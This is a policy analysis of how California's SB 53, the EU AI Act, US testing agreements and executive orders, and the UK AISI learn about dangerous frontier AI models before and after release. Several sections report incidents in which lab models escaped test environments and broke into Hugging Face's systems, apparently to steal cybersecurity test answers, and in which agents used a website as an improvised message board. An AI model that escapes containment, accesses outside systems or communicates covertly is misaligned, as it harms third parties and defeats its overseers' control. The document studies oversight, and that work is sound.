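Many of the Claude models released in 2026 were probably not frontier models under California law. Anthropic may well still be a frontier developer, since one model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is enough. Nesov notes that Kaplan's wording is consistent with Mythos and Fable having exceeded it. But a company's status does not bring its smaller models under the act. For a Claude model below the threshold, Anthropic would owe no transparency report or internal-use summary, and if the model deceived its developers, the act would encourage Anthropic to report it but not require it to.

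Better training methods will bring more models under the act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods can achieve the same result with about a third of the computing. If both guesses are right, a lab could now build an equally capable model with 10²⁶ operations and not have to produce a transparency report, because the act covers only models that use *more* than that. The figures are rough, and a lab at the frontier would probably use the saved computing to train a stronger model, though a company slightly behind the frontier might not.

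Changing the threshold will take legislation. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but the legislature replaced that power with annual recommendations from the state's Department of Technology. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify which models are covered. Kaplan's remark about public estimates suggests that outsiders often cannot verify this currently.

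A different measurement would have its own gaps. Kaplan's article focuses on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Labs can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A threshold based on loss would miss a jump in capability that came only from better reinforcement learning.

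### The first year of reporting

Outsiders have little evidence of how well the confidential filings work. Beginning in January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined details of the incidents it has reviewed. The act requires no such report for the internal-use summaries. For the first year, the public can judge how well the filings work mainly from disputes.

The first alleged violation came in February 2026, over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company had classed as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards its own framework required at that level, which were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or hiding its true capabilities. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded to Fortune (2026) that the wording was "ambiguous"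 and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model. A company that writes its own framework can also explain afterwards what it meant. But the public could debate OpenAI's compliance only because the company had published both the framework and the safety report.

In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was a pre-release model more capable than anything OpenAI had on sale, KQED reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. It seems like the sort of event an early-warning law should catch, but the models had apparently been trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, which falls far short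 of a death or a billion dollars of damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar breakouts, which did not trigger the law either.

By late August, OpenAI itself wanted a stronger law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In September, *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) directed state agencies to study whether critical safety incidents should include a range of events in which developers lose control of a model. The resulting recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), include wider incident reporting. Until the legislature acts, labs can lawfully choose not to report a breakout like July's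 to Cal OES.

California also used its ordinary investigative powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, then subpoenaed details of its models' security and risks (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November he sued the company, blaming the hack on its lack of safeguards (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The suit came four months after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. A subpoena can obtain far more information than a quarterly summary, but Bonta needed a public incident to start from.

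Under SB 53 itself, only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so each fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A lab with a valuable secret might accept the fine, although a public finding that it had misled the state could do it more harm.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which began with a watchdog reading published documents, roughly fits that prediction. California has since passed laws that set standards for independent verifiers, but the laws do not require labs to hire one.

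*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, assesses SB 53 more favourably. The report, whose lead writer was Scott Singer, presents the act as a way to gather evidence before legislators know enough to write detailed rules. In its account, companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check their claims. The text of the act better supports ARI's view on checking, because California's agencies received no power to inspect a lab or repeat its tests. The Carnegie report accepts that the law is incomplete and calls for stronger outside assessment, for the government to receive enough information on serious incidents, and for a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. SB 53 currently requires almost nothing on that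 last subject. One contributor has since joined Cal OES, which receives developers' reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which submits them.

### New York, Illinois and federal law

New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The report considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws differ most clearly in timing. New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. New York's deadline could bring a report 12 days sooner once a reportable event has happened, but it doesn't help with a capability that no law treats as an incident.

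Federal law could still displace the state reporting channels. Congress considered and dropped a ban on state AI laws in 2025, and that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. SB 53 yields where it conflicts with federal law that takes precedence. It also lets Cal OES accept a federal incident-reporting scheme in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict, even if that scheme sends no reports to California. Labs that chose this route would still have to send the state their internal-use summaries, because the substitution covers only incident reporting.

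## What must developers report to the European Union?

Under the European Union's AI Act, the strictest duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, start at 10²⁵ training operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so the Act probably covers many of the Claude models that fall outside SB 53. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. The Act also lets officials demand documents from a lab and test its models, which California's agencies cannot do under SB 53.

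Those companies' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### How a model becomes a systemic-risk model

A systemic-risk model is a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Recital 111, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data in this total; SB 53 does not mention such computing. A developer can argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission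 decides.

The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing than the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The Commission's FAQ mentions a model's autonomy and use of tools as possible grounds. But the Commission has to know about a model before it can designate it. It can also change the threshold itself, whereas California would have to pass a law.

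Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will. The second trigger allows early notice. Recital 112 explains that labs plan their training runs and reserve computing in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.

Suppose the imaginary lab from the earlier example realises on 1 December, the day training starts, that the run will pass 10²⁵ operations. It has to notify the Commission by 15 December, eleven weeks before a checkpoint becomes able to attack water plants. If the lab already knew this when it reserved the chips in the autumn, the notice was due that autumn.

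The lab has to show in the notice that the model meets the condition, usually by estimating its training compute. It does not have to predict what the model will be able to do, and in December it may not know. Officials therefore learn that a large model is coming, but not whether it will be dangerous.

EU regulators may also receive too many notices to learn much from any one. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models might cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, though they had written their rules for about five to 15 companies. Once every serious model crosses the threshold, doing so will not indicate a jump in capability, although an unusually large computing estimate might.

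In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as the same model. So if a developer has already notified the Commission about a model and then greatly improves it through reinforcement learning, Article 52 does not clearly require a second notice.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the text, which Zacherl helped to draft as a vice-chair. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers systemic-risk models.

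Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In July 2025, xAI said it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act but can show compliance in another way. Such companies may receive more requests for information, according to the Commission's guidelines. Signing does not prove compliance. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, says such codes have "limited legal effect".

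| What the AI Office receives | What it can learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| Notice under Article 52 | A model meets, or will meet, the systemic-risk condition | Within two weeks of the model meeting it or the lab knowing that it will |
| Safety framework | When the lab will test, what risks it will accept, and when it expects more dangerous models | Within five business days of the lab approving the framework, which it must do within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release |
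| Model Report | Test results, safeguards and the lab's reasons for going ahead | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the lab sends an interim report |
| Updated Model Report | Material changes in the model or its risks | Within five business days of the lab approving the update; at least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions |

The framework includes a forecast, which SB 53 does not require. For its main categories of risk, the lab must define tiers of capability, then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. For example, an official could read in January that a lab expects to reach its next tier of cyber capability in the spring. The forecast may be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. It may be wrong, but it gives officials a reason to ask about a particular capability before the lab has tested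 for it.

During training, the lab must run quick evaluations at "trigger points" it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of computing or before more staff get access. Worrying results should lead to a fuller assessment. The lab may continue developing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. But the Code does not require the lab to send the AI Office each result as it arrives. For a new model, officials may see nothing until they receive the Model Report.

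That report must include all the evaluation results needed to understand the model's systemic risks, an explanation of how the lab elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The lab may redact the copy it sends to the AI Office only where national security law requires it. That exception could matter for American labs if their tests involve classified material.

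The report must also cover some of what a government would need to know about the pace of AI development. The lab must describe how it uses the model to develop other models and how it intends to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of AI. It must mention new training methods or scaling laws that change the risks. The Code does not require the lab to report how much faster its research has become.

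But the full report can arrive after the release. If the imaginary lab releases its model on 1 June, the Model Report is due that day, 91 days after the capability appeared and two weeks before the attack on the utility. If the AI Office thinks the lab is acting in good faith, the lab can send an interim report and delay the full one until about 22 June. In the interim report, the lab must justify its decision to release and describe any material change in the wider risks, but it may leave out the detailed test results. Officials could therefore receive those results a week after the attack.

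The EU could learn some things sooner through updates to existing reports. If a model already has a report and its capabilities change materially, the lab must update the report within a "reasonable" time. If the lab made the change deliberately and is putting the new version on the market, it must update the report before release. The Code does not specify a number of days for reporting a change that stays inside the lab.

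### Reporting a serious incident

Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code turns this phrase into deadlines, which run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Harm to which the model directly or indirectly led | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
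| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the reporting period. The Code's incident categories, unlike most of California's, also cover a serious breach in which nobody is hurt. If the imaginary lab learned on 15 June that its model had helped to cripple a water plant, its report would be due in Brussels on 17 June, after the attack but 13 days before California's ordinary deadline.

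The Commission has published a template for these reports. Its contents, set out in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, match the Code's. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any recommendations for the authorities. A root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses can come later. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The law firm points out that the template lacks a clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final.

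Deciding which events count as serious incidents is harder. The Act's own definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. It does not list cybersecurity breaches separately, so a company that has not signed the Code could argue that it need not report the theft of a model's weights unless the theft leads to one of those harms.

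OpenAI's filings show how much discretion even a signatory has over what to report. The company reported the July break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it did not report two other cases, one in which its agents targeted a software registry called RubyGems and one in which they used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Outside researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw at RubyGems. OpenAI replied that they had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. If OpenAI is right, the law may not have required a report, but the AI Office then depends on the company's own view of what its agents were doing, unless an outsider notices.

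### Does the Act cover a model that stays inside the lab?

Whether the Act covers a model in purely internal use is disputed, and the text supports two readings.

On the narrow reading, the duties apply only once a developer places a model on the market, which the Act defines as first making it available in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development activity before that point. Recital 97 mostly supports this reading. It exempts a company's use of its own model for "purely internal processes" if these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A lab could therefore have the world's most capable model and not have to report on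 it to the EU.

The broad reading relies on the conditions in that exemption and on the sentence that follows it. A model that writes the code for a lab's commercial products could well be essential to a service, and the Commission's guidelines list using a model for essential internal processes as an example of placing it on the market. The next sentence of Recital 97 adds that systemic-risk models, because of the harm they could do, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

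Where a lab uses its model may also matter. Under recital 97, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a company's own use of a system in the Union. If engineers in Dublin used an internal coding agent, the Commission could argue that the underlying model was on the EU market. That argument would be weaker if the lab used the agent only in San Francisco.

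The two-week notice also fits the broad reading. It would be much less useful if labs had no duties until release, and the Code implies that notice comes earlier, since it counts the framework's deadline both forward from the notice and back from the release. Signatories go further by promising to assess risks throughout a model's life, and the Code's definition of "use" explicitly includes the company's own use.

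Still, recitals do not bind on their own, although courts use them to interpret the articles. The word "always" may mean only that systemic-risk models lose the exemption for internal processes, in which case the research exclusion would still apply to them. This narrow reading seems stronger for a model in training or under test. It seems weaker for a finished model that spends months writing a company's commercial software, because that is hard to describe as research. A model that helps design its successor falls in between. The lab can say that it is using the model for research, which the exclusion literally covers, but this use could speed up the lab's progress most. Only the Court of Justice can settle which reading is correct.

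In many cases the Commission may not need to win this argument. The guidelines treat a further-trained version of a model that the lab already sells as the same model, so the duties already apply even if the new version is only used internally. Under the Code, a model's risk assessment similarly covers its most advanced versions, including those with few safeguards. This reasoning does not apply to a model that a lab trains from scratch for internal use.

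Even if the broad reading is right, a Model Report is due only when a model reaches the market, so the Code sets no clear due date for a report on a model that never does. The Commission could still expect the initial notice and reports of serious incidents, and it could ask for more, but the lab would have no deadline for sending the test results.

The dispute now matters in practice because the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the July break-ins, in which their models got into outside organisations' systems during tests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers argue that the research exclusion puts such testing beyond the Act (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Commission could answer that Article 2(8) does not exclude "testing in real world conditions", but it is unclear whether that phrase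 covers a model that attacked a real company when nobody had planned a real-world test.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did report it, and one of the models involved had not been released. The report is weak evidence for the broad reading, since a company may report an incident as a precaution without accepting that it had to.

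### The power to ask, test and fine

Before August 2026 the Commission could only ask labs to cooperate, as it had to when it sought access to Mythos. Its AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require corrective measures. The law firm WSGR (2026) reports that the office still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use these powers if the dialogues do not resolve its concerns.

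Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission may test a model to judge compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission does not have to wait for an incident, but the Act does not make official testing a routine step before release.

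Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing an information request is itself an offence, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its recall, but neither step would stop a lab in California from using the model internally.

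The 2026 Omnibus extended the AI Office's exclusive authority over AI systems (products such as chatbots) that a company builds on a general-purpose model developed by itself or an affiliate. For the systems it supervises, the Office can now conduct on-site inspections, make companies' promises binding and impose periodic penalties. The recitals describe these as powers over systems, not models, so inspectors probably could not use them to enter a lab and examine a model that isn't part of any product. The Omnibus also delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, but it did not delay enforcement against general-purpose models.

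The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began, and put additional questions to developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the questions covered protection against theft of models by humans or AI, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring of models after release. She did not name the recipients. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

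These topics concern how a lab manages risk. From the answers, officials could learn whether a lab guards its weights well, but not necessarily that its newest checkpoint has become much better at hacking. To learn that, they would have to ask for recent test results, and the lab would have to consider the checkpoint a model that the Act covers.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that labs needed to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The steps reported so far are all demands for information, and none is a compelled evaluation or a fine. The Office has not yet shown that it can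 use its own tests to find something a lab missed or withheld.

### Does the AI Office have the staff to use this information?

Forecasts and test results are useful only if somebody at the AI Office can interpret them. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter praised the Office's technical staff but thought there were far too few of them. They wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. In the statement Zacherl reproduces, they also warned that it was "nobody's job" to follow frontier AI development and work out what it meant for the Office. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit and said the Commission should learn from Britain's AISI, which paid unusually high salaries for government and recruited directly from the labs.

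The Commission has since added expertise, though much of it is advisory. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Scientific Panel has 60 members, and the Office's lead scientific adviser is now Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying AI systems. The Commission has also sought outside contractors to help evaluate AI agents. An alert from the panel could prompt an investigation, but part-time advisers cannot replace staff who read every Model Report and run tests when the results look odd.

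A recital in the Omnibus calls for the Office to have enough permanent staff "with in-depth competences and technical expertise", but this is subject to the EU's normal budget process and so isn't guaranteed. Until the Office has those staff, a lab could report a capability jump accurately and on time, and weeks could pass before anyone there understood its importance.

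## What access do the US and UK governments get before a model is released?

Government teams in the United States and Britain have tested many frontier models before release, but they have no legal right to access any of them. They depend on pre-release access, which is a lab's permission to test a model before the public or customers can use it. The lab chooses which models to offer and how early. The European Union can demand access to a model but has not yet used that power to test one.

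### The agreements with CAISI

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic became the first labs to make testing agreements with the US government, through the AI Safety Institute, a new centre in the Department of Commerce. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI continued to test models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, many had expected it to switch from AI safety to speeding AI up.

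On 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Commerce announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the president's AI plan. A spokesperson told Axios that those partnerships now reflected "updated MOUs". An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, usually records each side's intentions without legally binding either.

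The main public account of the terms is *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI can test a model before release and again afterwards. Labs frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because officials need to know what someone who stole the weights could get the model to do. The public version might refuse to plan an attack on a waterworks even though it is capable of planning one.

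The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. In 2024, companies worried about their legal position if a test showed that a model could infer nuclear secrets. A classified setting should make such a test easier to arrange. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government. Results can therefore reach people who defend networks or track biological threats without CAISI first having to identify them.

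By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. That figure probably overstates how much early warning the centre has had, because it seems to include tests done after release. NIST did not break down the total or say how many days CAISI had with each model. Its announcement mentions no minimum notice, no duty to offer every model and no penalty for holding one back. It does name CAISI as the industry's main point of contact for testing, so a lab with a worrying result now has an obvious office to call, as it did not in 2024.

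### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The day before Commerce announced the May agreements, news outlets reported that the White House was considering a requirement for government clearance of new models. The order that followed was milder. President Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. He signed an order in private on 2 June, which BGR calls a scaled-back version of the May draft. But an editor's note to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes the text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. If the leaked draft was the one Trump had rejected, he later signed nearly the same text.

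Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) covers new models in three parts.

Under section 3(a), agencies must develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. Secrecy is reasonable because a published test would show adversaries which skills worry the government, and labs could train their models on the questions. But outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible, and a lab cannot be sure whether its model meets it without asking. Agencies may share assessments with developers "as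 appropriate".

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or double the pace of a lab's research, would not be a covered frontier model unless it were also good at hacking. The best general models tend to be strong in several fields, so a cyber test may catch many of them, but it would miss a specialised biology model.

Section 3(b) tells the agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can do three things:

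- ask the government whether a model "under development" meets the definition;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get the model early.

The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner, and it gets access before the rest. In the text, the window is counted from the release to partners, although Fortune (2026) described it as up to a month before public release. Partners can get a model much earlier than the public does. Selected partners got the Mythos preview nine weeks before the public got Fable 5.

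Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the order alone to make the voluntary framework compulsory, but the clause does not limit Congress or the government's other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications". *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, calls the order the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI.

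Labs have to rely on their own agreements to protect their secrets. The order calls for rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, but under section 5 it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a lab could not sue under the order if its trade secrets leaked from an agency.

Section 2 covers what the government does with the information. It gave agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. CISA must also help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. CISA itself lacked access to Mythos Preview in April. If section 2 works, it could shorten the time defenders need to respond, and each day saved would help them as much as getting a warning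 a day earlier.

### When the 30 days begin

The 30-day window is counted back from the planned release date. Internal use does not trigger any deadline, however capable the model is or however many staff use it.

The earlier example of the imaginary lab shows how much this matters. The lab's checkpoint became dangerous on 2 March, its tests revealed the danger on 23 March, and the attack came on 15 June. Protecting the utilities takes 90 days. Suppose the lab cooperates fully with the framework and releases the model publicly on 1 June.

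| What the lab does | When officials can start work | Days until the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gives access 30 days before public release, with no earlier partners | 2 May | 44 |
| Gives access 30 days before a release to partners on 1 May | 1 April | 75 |
| Takes its own test result to the NSA the same day | 23 March | 84 |
| Asks the NSA to assess a checkpoint before its own test | 10 March | 97 |

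Only the last choice gives the government enough time, and it depends on the lab asking about a model that its own staff do not yet know is dangerous. The other three still help, since 75 days is far better than none, but in each case the utilities are not ready even though the lab has followed the order. The window is also a maximum, so a lab that gave the government only one day would still comply. BGR expected some disagreement over the length but thought a voluntary framework was a workable place to start.

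The framework would have worked better for Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model to its Project Glasswing partners on 7 April, so a full 30-day window would have opened on 8 March. That was 12 days after wide internal use began and three weeks before the press reported that Anthropic was warning officials. Some customers were already testing the model by 26 March. If they had counted as trusted partners, the window would have opened no later than 24 February, the day staff began using the model.

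This looked good on paper only because Anthropic moved quickly from internal use to outside access. If a lab held a model for six months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the window for government access could open five months in, and there would be no window for a model the lab never planned to release.

The remaining option is for labs to consult the government during development. A lab that plans to sell its model has some reason to do this, because a surprise designation in the week before launch could disrupt its plans and its partners'. That reason doesn't apply to a model meant only for the lab's own researchers. The lab might still consult the NSA from a sense of duty or to get help guarding the weights, but officials would then be relying on goodwill to learn about the models they are least likely to hear about in any other way.

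### An unpublished framework and a quieter CAISI

The agencies had until 1 August to produce the framework. The White House finalised it that month but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News. The order outlines the framework, so the public knows roughly what the labs can do under it, but not which labs have joined, whether the agencies have set a firmer period than "up to 30 days", or what officials do if a test result alarms them.

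In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). This delays warnings to everyone who relied on the published reports, such as state agencies and smaller allies, but not necessarily to the US government, because testers can still brief its officials in private.

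CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly forced out in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British AISI's. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

By the autumn CAISI also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary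 had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce and said that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI.

In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story's sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously, but it fits the October report.

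Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Both could be right. If the testers report straight to the president's staff, a finding may take only hours to reach someone who can act on it. But the same staff could withhold it from Congress, the states and allied governments.

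Labs can contact several US government offices about a model. CAISI is officially the industry's main contact for testing, the NSA designates covered models, and the National Cyber Director's office has told labs which governments may see their models first. A lab that wants to cooperate could easily tell one of these offices and assume that the others will be informed.

### The White House Accord

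On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of their models. The companies promised technical controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as an instruction to "police yourselves". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* adds that it leaves room for federal legislation later.

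The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed some on 3 December, at a meeting with the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whose chairman is the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
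- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These deadlines cover only setting up the process, so the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments requires a company to send the auditor's findings to the government. The Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether companies keep their promises.

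The controls also have a different purpose from an early-warning system. They should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording fits the July break-in at Hugging Face well, but not a model that has become far better at hacking and has so far done only what its developers asked. An auditor monitoring for unexpected access might also notice such a gain in hacking ability, if the company gives the auditor access to its unreleased models.

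The accord and CAISI's agreements do not cover the same companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five developers whose testing agreements Commerce discussed in May.

The task force has been firmer about incidents. On 9 October it announced that AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, and called this a national security obligation (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The statement did not mention penalties or a means of enforcement. As in California, only an incident triggers the duty, so it would not cover a dangerous capability that a lab finds in its own tests.

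### Britain's access, and the American request to go first

The British government set up AISI in 2023, and leading labs have voluntarily let it test their models before release, an arrangement that worked well for Mythos Preview. AISI has more money than CAISI but a weaker position, because most of the models it wants to test belong to American companies.

AISI's pre-release access broke down in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. In its announcement, Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models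 with AISI until US agencies had tested them.

A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, either American agencies had already reviewed Mythos Preview when AISI tested it in April, or the policy had exceptions. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

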